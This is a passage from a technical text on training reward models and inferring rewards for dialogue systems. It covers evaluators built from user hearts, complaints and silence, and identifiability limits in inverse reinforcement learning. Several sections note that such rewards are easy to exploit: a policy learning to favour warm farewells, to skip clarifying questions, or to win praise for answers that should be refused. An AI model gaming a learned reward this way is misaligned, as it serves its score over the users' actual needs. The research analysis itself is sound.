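Lowe and colleagues observed that ADEM's scores tend to stay close to the average. They attributed this to the squared error, which heavily penalizes wrong extreme scores. They also warned that readers like generic replies, which suit almost any context, and that an evaluator trained on their ratings will score such replies highly too. They balanced the training data to stop ADEM from scoring replies by their length, but ADEM still gave high scores to some short replies unrelated to the conversation.

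ADEM was even weaker on systems it had not been trained on. The researchers left out all the replies from one source, trained ADEM on the rest and tested it on the replies they had left out. The correlation averaged 0.13, and for one of the programs it was 0.03. Part of the drop may be because replies from a single source differ less in quality. But a policy in training is in effect a new system after every few updates, so an evaluator used as a reward has to score unfamiliar replies throughout training.

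The formula is also risky to optimise. For a given context and reference, the score is a linear function of the vector that represents the response, so if a change to that vector raises the score, a larger change in the same direction raises it further. The formula therefore sets no limit on how friendly or detailed a reply should be.

A hotel company could use ADEM to test a new system on logged conversations, with the operators' replies as references, although a good reply may lose points for differing from the operator's. No reference is available during a live conversation, so to choose between replies the company would need the version of ADEM that uses only the context, which reached a correlation of 0.36. Some language-model judges also need a reference, including the GPT-4o judge in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

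## Evaluators trained on reactions in ordinary use

ADEM relied on ratings from paid readers. A chatbot with millions of users collects reactions without asking for them, such as hearts, thumbs-ups, complaints and rephrased questions. These reactions come from people using the chatbot for their own purposes, who often know whether a reply helped. But users react only when they feel like it, so an evaluator trained on their reactions learns what makes people react as well as what they like.

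### Turning hearts into a score

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train an evaluator called P[Love], which estimates the probability that a response will receive one. They built it in four steps:

1. Label each response in the log 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. About 0.1% of responses have one.
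2. Collect a million examples, with hearts on 10% of them. A random million would contain only about 1,000 hearts.
3. Attach the context, which consists of up to ten earlier turns and the user's latest message.
4. Take a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, replace its output layer with one that produces a single probability p, and train it to predict the label y.

The training minimises the average of

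L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is called binary cross-entropy. If the model gives a response a 20% chance of a heart, the loss is 1.61 if the heart came and 0.22 if it didn't. The model gets the lowest average loss by giving each response the share of hearts among similar examples. Raising hearts to 10% of the data inflates these probabilities, so that a response with a real chance of 0.1% may get a score of around 10%. The order of the responses stays the same, and re-ranking needs only the order.

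Han and colleagues chose hearts because they are plentiful in absolute numbers, clearly positive, and related to whether people come back. They checked the last point with a logistic regression predicting whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart rate was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. If 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds corresponds to a return rate of 31.6%.

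The link is rather weak. Hearts appear on one response in a thousand, so a difference of ten percentage points is enormous. By the same formula, doubling the overall heart rate would correspond to an increase in the odds of less than 0.1%. People who like the chatbot may also give more hearts and return more often regardless of its replies. The analysis gives a slight reason to prefer hearts to thumbs-ups, but it doesn't show that responses that receive hearts make users more likely to return.

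### How well P[Love] predicts hearts

Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. P[Love] scored a randomly chosen response with a heart higher than a randomly chosen response without one 85% of the time. This measure is known as AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.

The two responses usually come from different conversations, which makes the test easier than choosing between two replies to the same person. Hearts are more common in chats about companionship and personal writing. Suppose half of all responses belong to companionship chats, where 0.3% get a heart, and half to travel bookings, where 0.05% do. An evaluator that recognised only the kind of chat would reach 68% accuracy. This would not help with re-ranking, where all the candidate replies belong to the same chat.

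Han and colleagues examined part of this problem in a separate experiment. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two responses to each prompt, and randomly kept one response from each pair, labelled 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had not. A model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. So a classifier can learn to rank replies without comparing two replies to the same prompt during training. But because the kept response was chosen at random, the prompt gave no clue to the label. In a real log the prompt is a strong clue, so the experiment does not test the shortcut that an evaluator trained on hearts is most likely to learn, which is to predict the label from the prompt rather than the reply.

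P[Love] did very well at comparing whole systems. Meta had already run A/B tests of ten chatbot models, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues had each model answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its P[Love] scores. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had observed in how often live users gave hearts. As with ADEM, averaging cancels out most of the errors on individual replies, and using the same prompts for every model means that none scores higher because it happened to have more affectionate chats.

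With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. A company could use such a score to stop a release that users would like less, if hearts are a fair measure of liking. Han and colleagues recommend doing this only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because P[Love] mainly captures a positive tone. They predicted several other signals about as well, but warn that slow ones such as retention are much harder to predict from a response.

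P[Love] tended to give its highest scores to warm, empathetic responses, often farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, although Han and colleagues noticed that users do give hearts to answers they believe to be correct. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely send a heart after being refused. Removing unsafe examples with a light filter hardly helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety score.

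### What users write next

Users who complain about a response often say what was wrong with it, while a heart reaction doesn't show what they liked. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator on users' next messages in WildChat, a public log of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They first had a language model sort 10,000 of these messages, and it classified 17% as negative feedback, 1% as positive feedback and 82% as having no clear feedback.

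Such figures depend heavily on how feedback is defined. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*) also used a language model to classify messages in WildChat, and it labelled 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback. Excluding the opening message of each conversation, which can't contain feedback, raises the share to 36%, about twice the 17% above. Jin and colleagues counted any clarification or refinement of the request as feedback. Praise was rare by either count.

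For the training data, Peng and colleagues used five levels:

| Level | What the user's next message does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the response |
| 2 | Corrects an error |
| – | Gives no clear verdict (discarded) |
| 3 | Engages with the response, for example with a related question |
| 4 | Expresses satisfaction |

The classifier assigned the middle level unless there was strong evidence for another. The researchers then counted an unclear message as positive if it closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback, which added about 12,310 examples. They also used the classifier to find complaints about justified refusals and correct 572 labels. This left 186,000 examples, each with a conversation, a response and a level y from 1 to 4.

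The evaluator, WildReward, doesn't treat the levels as equally spaced. For each response x it answers three yes-or-no questions, namely whether the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training adds up the binary cross-entropy of the three answers, so an example at level 3 has the correct answers yes, yes and no. The score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the level that the model expects on average.

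Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models, most of which had learned from large sets of response pairs in which the preferred response was known. The benchmarks contain responses of known quality. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives the highest score among the eight models on each benchmark, so no single model achieved all of the scores in that column.

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best rival |
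|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward lost on five benchmarks but won on the hard version of RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator can avoid favouring answers for their attractive style or greater length, and on the correctness part of PPE, which tests objective accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest that it won on these two because users complain about answers that are long and wrong. This would also explain the contrast with P[Love], since users give hearts for tone but often complain about errors.

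The 572 corrected refusals, 0.3% of the labels, raised the accuracy of a version with 4 billion parameters from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that a chatbot should refuse. Its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful response was the right choice, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction was worth making, but the evaluator went from scoring refusals too low to sometimes scoring them too high. Since so few labels can have this much effect, a company would want to check such cases by hand.

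WildReward also did better when the same number of examples came from ten times as many people. In a final test, Peng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write eight responses to each prompt and trained it to prefer the one WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when one of the rival reward models did the scoring. Some of these benchmarks check answers to maths questions and others use a language model as judge, so the gain is not evidence that users were happier.

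### Using the content of a complaint

A level from 1 to 4 throws away most of what the user wrote. If a traveller replies that the list of hotels should include prices, a system can rewrite the list with prices and learn to prefer the new version. Jin and colleagues did this with complaints from WildChat. They trained the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of responses and no separate reward model during training. It maximises

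log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where Δ⁺ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the preferred response is under the new policy than under the original one, and Δ⁻ is the same for the other response. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the training separates the two.

Their second method covers messages that drew no feedback. A language model summarises a user's past conversations in a short description, for example that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. The policy writes 64 responses to a new message, and a reward model given the description picks the best and the worst as a training pair. The reward model was an existing one trained on other data, so the user's history affects its choice only through the description.

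Users want different kinds of answers, so an evaluator that ignores who is asking will tend to favour the more common preferences. Among 5,000 users, 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers for beginners.

For the test, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each new response was better than the one ChatGPT had originally given. The table shows the percentage of new responses that o3 judged better.

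| Training of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Suits this user | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the user's history | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the history | 61.0 | 51.3 |

Most of the overall improvement came from training that used neither complaints nor histories. The complaint added 5.7 points overall and the history 3.4, although the history added 8.3 points on suiting the individual user. In a human study, ten participants preferred the two full methods to the untrained model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. The participants didn't compare the full methods with the versions in the second and fourth rows, so the study doesn't show how much the complaints and histories helped.

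Two features of the experiment probably affected how useful the complaints were. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its responses in the log with new ones by Llama, so users appeared to complain about answers they had never seen. The researchers also discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, the gain over the untrained model shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Complaints apparently provide some good ideas for improvement and many bad ones, and the method needs a second evaluator to separate them.

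### How noisy the complaints are

Before training on complaints, Liu and colleagues examined the quality of the signal. Feedback is hard to detect. In conversations where people had labelled every user message, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. Peng and colleagues used a larger language model and judged its labels to be mostly right in a sample of 200.

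Praise can also be misleading. Prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users congratulated a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, and some of them were encouraging it to go further. An evaluator that treats all praise as a sign of quality would learn to reward such answers.

To test whether the feedback helped in training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of responses that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on them. With data from WildChat, a Mistral model trained on the versions written with the complaint scored 6.32 on the short questions of MT-Bench, compared with 5.77 for one trained on the versions written without it. On the harder WildBench, the scores were 31.8 and 51.7, respectively. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model that learns to guess unstated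 wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame how such studies measure success. They had two models revise responses that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of cases in which the larger model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. A language-model judge still tended to choose the revisions made without the complaint. Even when only the complaint-based revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

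For real conversations, the verdict on whether a revision had fixed the problem also came from a language model, which agreed only weakly with human annotators (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.24). The evidence is more convincing for responses into which the researchers deliberately inserted an error, such as a reversed condition in code, where the agreement was 0.81. The complaint raised the larger model's success on these from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only one revision was correct, the judge recognised it in 54.6% of cases. The judge seems to miss the errors that the model couldn't find on its own, which are those for which a user's complaint is most valuable.

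Some of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured may therefore be the judge's mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised responses and trained no models, so it is still unclear how much of the loss such mistakes explain.

They also found that only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone who might make the same request. For example, a traveller who answers a list of hotels with "I need parking" is adding a requirement, and the list was fine for travellers without a car. An evaluator meant for all users should ignore this complaint, but one with access to the traveller's history could use it.

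### When silence hides satisfaction

Complaints at least identify some of the bad responses. Logs of hearts, thumbs-ups or copied text show only approval or no reaction, and P[Love] counts no reaction as a 0, even though most satisfied users don't react either.

Suppose response A, a plain statement of the cancellation rules, pleases 60% of travellers, and 1% of those react. Response B, a friendly message that ends by wishing the traveller a lovely holiday, pleases 50%, and 3% of those react. Reactions then follow 0.6% of the A responses and 1.5% of the B responses, so the evaluator scores B higher, and more data would only reinforce that ranking.

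Silence alone would not reverse the order. If 2% of pleased travellers reacted to either response, the rates would be 1.2% for A and 1.0% for B, and A would still rank higher. Because A pleases 60% of travellers and B pleases 50%, the order reverses only if pleased travellers are more than 1.2 times as likely to react to B as to A. When two responses are similar in quality, even a small difference in how likely people are to react to them can reverse the ranking.

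Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, proposed a correction called ImplicitRM. It describes each response by two hidden yes-or-no facts. Y* is 1 if the user is pleased, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to react to this response. The log shows a reaction only if both are 1:

Y = Y* × T

This divides the travellers into four groups, three of which look the same in the log:

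| Traveller | A | B | The log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased, disposed to react | 0.6% | 1.5% | A reaction |
| Pleased, not disposed to react | 59.4% | 48.5% | Silence |
| Not pleased, disposed to react | 0.4% | 1.5% | Silence |
| Not pleased, not disposed to react | 39.6% | 48.5% | Silence |

ImplicitRM trains two estimators, one for the probability p that a response pleases and one for the probability t that the user is disposed to react. From these it calculates how likely a silent user is to be pleased:

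q = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For A this is 0.594/0.994, or 59.8%. Training counts a silent response to A as 59.8% of a success and 40.2% of a failure, whereas P[Love] would count it as a complete failure. A response with a reaction counts as a full success. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy as before, with q in place of the label. A matching loss trains the estimator of t. The program fills in the missing labels from its current estimates, holds those labels fixed while it updates both estimators, and repeats.

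Wang and colleagues prove that this loss equals, on average, the loss that the true preferences would give, provided that the calculated group probabilities are correct. That condition is demanding because the log gives only the product pt. A product of 0.6%, for example, could be 60% × 1% or 20% × 3%. If the program starts with the second pair, it calculates that 19.5% of silent users are pleased. Adding those who reacted brings the total back to 20%, so nothing in this calculation corrects the starting estimate. The two estimators also play interchangeable roles in the formulas, so the reactions alone don't identify which one measures pleasure. Only patterns across many responses and the design of the estimators can distinguish them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will do so correctly.

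The method also assumes that users pleased with a given response are as inclined to react as other users, and that every reaction signals approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a misplaced click violates the second assumption. A heart sent sarcastically would also violate it.

They tested ImplicitRM on three collections of rated responses, from which they generated artificial reactions. The figures are shares of the variation in the true preferences that each method explained:

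| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as disapproval | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Best of 14 other corrections | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Treating silence as disapproval wastes information, and ImplicitRM improves on the alternatives by a few points. However, the test doesn't include a case like that of A and B, because a simulated user's chance of reacting depended only on whether the response was good. The lowest share of good responses that got a reaction in any simulation was 10%. In Meta's chatbot, where 0.1% of responses get a heart, only 0.2% of the good ones do if half of all responses please the user.

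A company could get the missing information by showing A and B to random travellers and asking all of them whether they were satisfied. About 400 answers for each would usually be enough to tell a satisfaction rate of 60% from one of 50%. Dividing the reaction rate by the satisfaction rate would then give t for each kind of response. Nearly everyone asked would have to answer, because otherwise the survey would have the same problem as the hearts.

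### Four biases in Meta's signals

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe similar difficulties in another Meta product, which lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a separate classifier, with the same loss as P[Love], for each of five signals: hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. They report four biases.

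Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a question that clarifies what they want. They usually wait for the final answer, and the classifiers learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. In the hotel conversation, asking whether the traveller would accept three stars would earn no credit, although the booking depended on it. A policy trained on such a score could learn to guess what users want instead of asking them.

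Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when both sides are exchanging goodbyes, thanks and compliments, so the classifiers score pleasantries too highly. The other signal, whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, should undervalue farewells, because users are less likely to write again after one. It would also count three successes when a traveller rephrases an unanswered question three times. Combining the two signals may offset some of the error on farewells, but it doesn't correct the error on unanswered questions.

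The ratio of positive to negative labels differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict labels well mostly by recognising the use rather than assessing the quality of the response, as in the example of companionship chats and travel bookings.

A user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply. The classifiers relied too much on the mood of the preceding turns and too little on the latest response.

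How much these biases matter depends on how a company uses the score. A cheerful conversation or a popular use raises the scores of all possible replies to a message. If it raises them equally, re-ranking doesn't change. But it does distort comparisons between logs from different periods, and it distorts selection when a company keeps every response above a certain score as training data. Delayed feedback and farewells directly affect the choice between replies, because a policy can decide to skip a question or say goodbye.

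Nie and colleagues concluded that these classifiers should not be used directly in reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit, and a disappointing production release reinforced this view. They based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of responses, because they could control the quality and mix of those data. They kept only the classifiers for thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and used these as additional scores when choosing which responses to train on.

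## What inferred rewards and learned evaluators each recover

IRL and a learned evaluator can favour opposite replies when applied to the same log. Suppose an online shop has a log of 100 refund requests. The operator began by asking for the order number in 80 of them and by apologising in the other 20. Customers said thanks after 8 of the questions (10%) and 10 of the apologies (50%).

Asking was four times as common as apologising. If maximum-entropy IRL treats the reply as a single choice, it therefore gives asking a reward that is higher by

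ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

An evaluator trained to predict whether the user will say thanks gives asking for the order number a score of 0.1 and apologising a score of 0.5. A re-ranker using this evaluator would always apologise, while a policy that maximised the inferred reward would always ask.

Both calculations are correct. IRL measures how often operators chose each reply, and the evaluator measures how often customers thanked them for it. If operators had used the two replies equally often, and each reply had kept its rate of thanks, the IRL advantage would be zero and the evaluator's scores would not change. Neither calculation measures whether customers got the refund, so the results would be the same if the shop had paid everyone who gave an order number or nobody at all.

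### How much of the reward an operator's choices reveal

An operator who thinks ahead asks for the order number because of what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what the choices of such an operator reveal. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, every reward that explains the operator's behaviour has the form

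r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ sets how random the choices are, and v(s) is the value of being in state s, including everything the operator expects to happen afterwards. The log contains the operator's choices but not v, and Cao and colleagues proved that any function v gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, if knowing the order number is worth 3 points more than having apologised, the immediate reward for asking is 1.39 − 2.7 = −1.31 relative to apologising. If the two resulting states are equally valuable, it is +1.39. Operators behave the same way in both cases. Treating the reply as a single choice assumes that v is constant, which Cao and colleagues describe as tacitly assuming that the demonstrator is myopic. The 1.39 therefore makes more sense as the operators' overall judgement of the two replies, including their consequences,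 and the log does not show how much of it belongs to the reply itself.

With 50 states and 10 possible replies in each, a reward function has 500 values. The operator's reply probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only 450 independent numbers. This leaves one reward value per state undetermined.

The problem is worse if the method assumes that operators are always optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal. A reward qualifies if an operator could not do better by changing one action and then returning to that policy. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb.

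In the refund example, operators asked the question 80 times and apologised 20 times. Maximum-entropy IRL excludes the zero reward here, since operators with nothing to gain from either reply would use both equally often, and it gives the question an advantage of 1.39. If operators are instead assumed to be strictly optimal, the advantage is zero, because they would use both replies in the same situation only if the two were equally good.

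### Moving reward from one turn to another

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 once the conversation is over. Then replace the reward r with

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

GDPL's shaping term has this form. To see why the change is harmless, add up the extra terms over a conversation that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

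[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel and the final one is zero, so all conversations that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount. The policy with the highest expected return therefore stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

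If Φ is −3 when the operator has the order number and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, asking for the number loses 3 points. The operator gets them back only on the last turn, when the conversation ends and Φ returns to 0. This doesn't affect a policy trained on complete conversations, but a developer who re-ranked replies by the reward of each turn would count only the loss and send the apology. To compare two replies, the developer also has to estimate what follows each, because an inferred reward doesn't measure the quality of a single reply.

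### What more data can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data. They consider a data source good enough for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
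|---|---|
| Choices of an always optimal operator | Everything except which actions are best |
| Choices of an operator who makes random errors, fewer when more is at stake | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Exact scores for complete conversations | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for turns that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of conversations | Only rewards for impossible turns |

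Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones, which reveal only the order of the fragments. If people pick the worse fragment more often when the two are close in quality, the error rate also reveals how far apart they are.

For refunds, it matters a lot which result earns the reward. Suppose a submitted claim has a 50% chance of approval. A reward of 10 for approval and 0 for refusal averages 5 per claim, and so does a reward of 0 for approval and 10 for refusal. If offering a voucher instead is worth 4, operators should submit the claim under either reward, so their choices can't reveal whether they want customers to get their money.

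While the approval rate stays at 50%, this makes no difference to a system that copies their aims. If the shop raises the rate to 90%, a claim is worth 9 points under the reward that favours approval and 1 point under the other. Under the other reward, the system would now offer vouchers because too many claims succeed.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small change is enough to create this danger. They measured the distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1, by how differently the rewards rank policies. Among the rewards compatible with the standard models of behaviour, some pairs are at the maximum distance in the new environment even if it differs from the old one in a single state. The same is true if the discount factor changes slightly.

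These worst-case results show that behaviour doesn't rule out a perverse reward, though a sensible program might never choose one. But a dialogue system's environment includes its users, the shop's rules and the software it can call, all of which change regularly. Any protection the company has comes from the program's assumptions about the reward, so the company needs to check them.

### Preferences or mistakes?

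The results so far assume that the developer knows how operators turn their aims into behaviour. Skalse and Abate also examined what happens if the developer is wrong about this. Misjudging how consistently operators choose the better reply only rescales the inferred reward. If operators are twice as consistent as the model assumes, the true advantage of asking is 0.69 instead of the inferred 1.39, but asking still ranks higher. A model that assumes operators make random errors also recovers the right optimal policies as long as, in each situation, real operators sometimes use every reply and use the best one most often.

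Operators who follow a bad script would break this condition. If they ask for the order number because a manager insists on it, even though the software could look it up, IRL will treat asking as valuable. A model that assumes strictly optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from it, and none of the standard models is robust to errors in the discount factor or in the description of how the environment responds.

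Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the difficulty is more basic. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, which stands for all of a person's reasoning and biases:

π = p(R)

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Suppose an operator always follows the script. At least three extreme explanations fit:

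- The operator has no preferences, and the planner follows the script whatever the reward.
- The operator gets a reward for each step of the script, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
- The operator gets a penalty for each step of the script, and the planner looks for the largest penalty.

A more natural explanation of the behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. An operator who wants customers to get refunds and plans well acts exactly like one who wants to deny refunds and always plans as badly as possible.

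The usual remedy in science is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A few lines of code can build each extreme explanation from the behaviour itself, so these explanations are almost as short as any that fit. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length. They argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it would have to account for people tending to offer a price closer to an irrelevant number they have just seen, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

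The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the reasonable explanation is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with arguments they call mostly qualitative. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one if the behaviour is also complicated. A list of what an operator would do in every possible conversation would be enormous, but a few goals and habits might summarise it well. Similarly, physicists could explain any observation by writing it into the starting conditions of the universe, but preferring simple laws has worked well for them.

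This objection doesn't remove the mirror images, although a company can exclude those by assuming that its operators generally mean to help. Ordinary cases are harder. An operator who apologises but never starts the refund may have forgotten, or may be trying to save the shop money. The shop would want a new system to correct the forgetfulness but might want it to keep saving money, and the log looks the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the developer has to add what they call normative assumptions, such as a view of which choices count as mistakes. They compare this to Hume's point that statements about what is never establish what ought to be.

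### Narrowing the possibilities

One kind of assumption limits what the reward can depend on. For example, the shop could assume that only paid refunds and the length of the conversation matter. Asking for an order number then has no value in itself, only the penalty for an extra turn, so the operators' preference for asking must be explained by the refunds it leads to. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the log is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. As with Abbeel and Ng's features, this approach works only if the shop has included everything that matters.

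Another approach is to watch the same people in different circumstances. Suppose the shop installs software that fills in the order number, so that asking for it no longer brings the refund closer. If operators now ask in only 10% of conversations, the reward for asking in itself is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 relative to apologising. Asking had a total advantage of 1.39 before the change, so having the number must have been worth 3.58 points to them. This calculation needs the logs from both before and after the change. If operators still asked 80% of the time, they might value the question itself or just be used to asking it.

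Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a few. The number grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, and mostly the reward's scale and zero point remain unknown, the same two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A constant reward still fits any behaviour. Cao and colleagues found that two sufficiently different environments, or the same environment with two discount factors, can be enough when operators choose with some randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to several experts who share a reward but work under different conditions.

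A company can rarely rearrange its business for such an experiment. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a more practical setting, where a system performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration only when it does something the person would not have done. A supervisor who steps in to correct a refund system provides this kind of data. However, observing a person in more environments does not separate their preferences from their mistakes, because they may have the same bias in all of them.

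The company needs other evidence for that. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other doesn't, but they also found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt to learn the biases and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties, while a 2021 study found that more accurate models of human behaviour reduced errors in the inferred reward. It would be easier for the company to ask operators why they apologised and to look up which customers got their money.

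### What a perfect evaluator would know

An evaluator has a more definite target. With unlimited data, it learns

P(thanks | conversation so far, reply)

which is the share of customers in the log who said thanks after that reply in that situation. There is no equivalent of shaping, and operators' competence doesn't matter. But this probability describes a particular group of customers and the replies they received. The log provides no direct evidence about a reply that nobody tried.

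Nor is the probability the effect of the reply. Suppose operators can see on their screens whether the shop has already approved the refund, and the evaluator can't. The 100 requests might divide like this:

| Refund | Thanks after asking | Thanks after apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Already approved | 8 of 12 | 10 of 15 |
| Not approved | 0 of 68 | 0 of 5 |
| All requests | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 |

Two thirds of the customers with an approved refund said thanks whichever reply they got, and none of the others did. Apologies look better only because 75% of the customers who received one had an approved refund, compared with 27% of all customers. The evaluator therefore correctly predicts that 2/3 × 75% = 50% of the customers who get an apology from an operator will say thanks. If a new system apologised to everyone, only 2/3 × 27% = 18% would say thanks, the same as if it asked everyone for the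 order number. More data of the same kind would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

The hidden information also distorts the inferred reward, so the original advantage of 1.39 for asking is wrong whether or not a refund was approved. With an approved refund, operators apologised slightly more often than they asked, so the advantage of asking is ln(12/15) = −0.22. Without one, it is ln(68/5) = 2.61.

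If the company records the refund status and includes it in the evaluator's input, this error disappears. The company can also choose the reply at random for some customers, which guards against errors from causes it hasn't thought of. Logs from a chatbot are less vulnerable to such errors than logs from human operators, provided that the evaluator receives all the input the chatbot received. Language models usually draw their replies partly at random, so two customers in the same situation may get different replies by chance alone.

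Even the true effect on the next message may be a poor guide to a reply's value. Suppose 10% of customers say thanks when asked for their order number, 90% of those asked then get a refund, and 60% of those refunded say thanks at the end. Asking leads to 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 expressions of thanks per customer. An apology that ends the conversation leads to 0.50, but an evaluator that predicts only whether the next message will contain thanks scores the apology five times as high as asking.

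The company could instead predict whether the customer says thanks by the end or comes back within a month. Such a prediction covers a longer period, but it also depends on what the operators in the log did next. If they usually apologised and then processed the refund, the apology gets credit for the refund, and a new system that only apologises will score too high.

Wang and colleagues try to correct for a separate problem, which is that some pleased customers don't react. Even with a perfect correction, an evaluator could still treat the satisfaction of customers who already had their refund as an effect of the apology.

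### What a comparison expresses

Comparisons between conversations, which Meta used for the main reward of its AI characters, raise a further question about time. Most methods assume that people prefer the fragment with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a fragment falls short of the best possible decisions. If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a fragment is

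V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the best return still achievable from a state.

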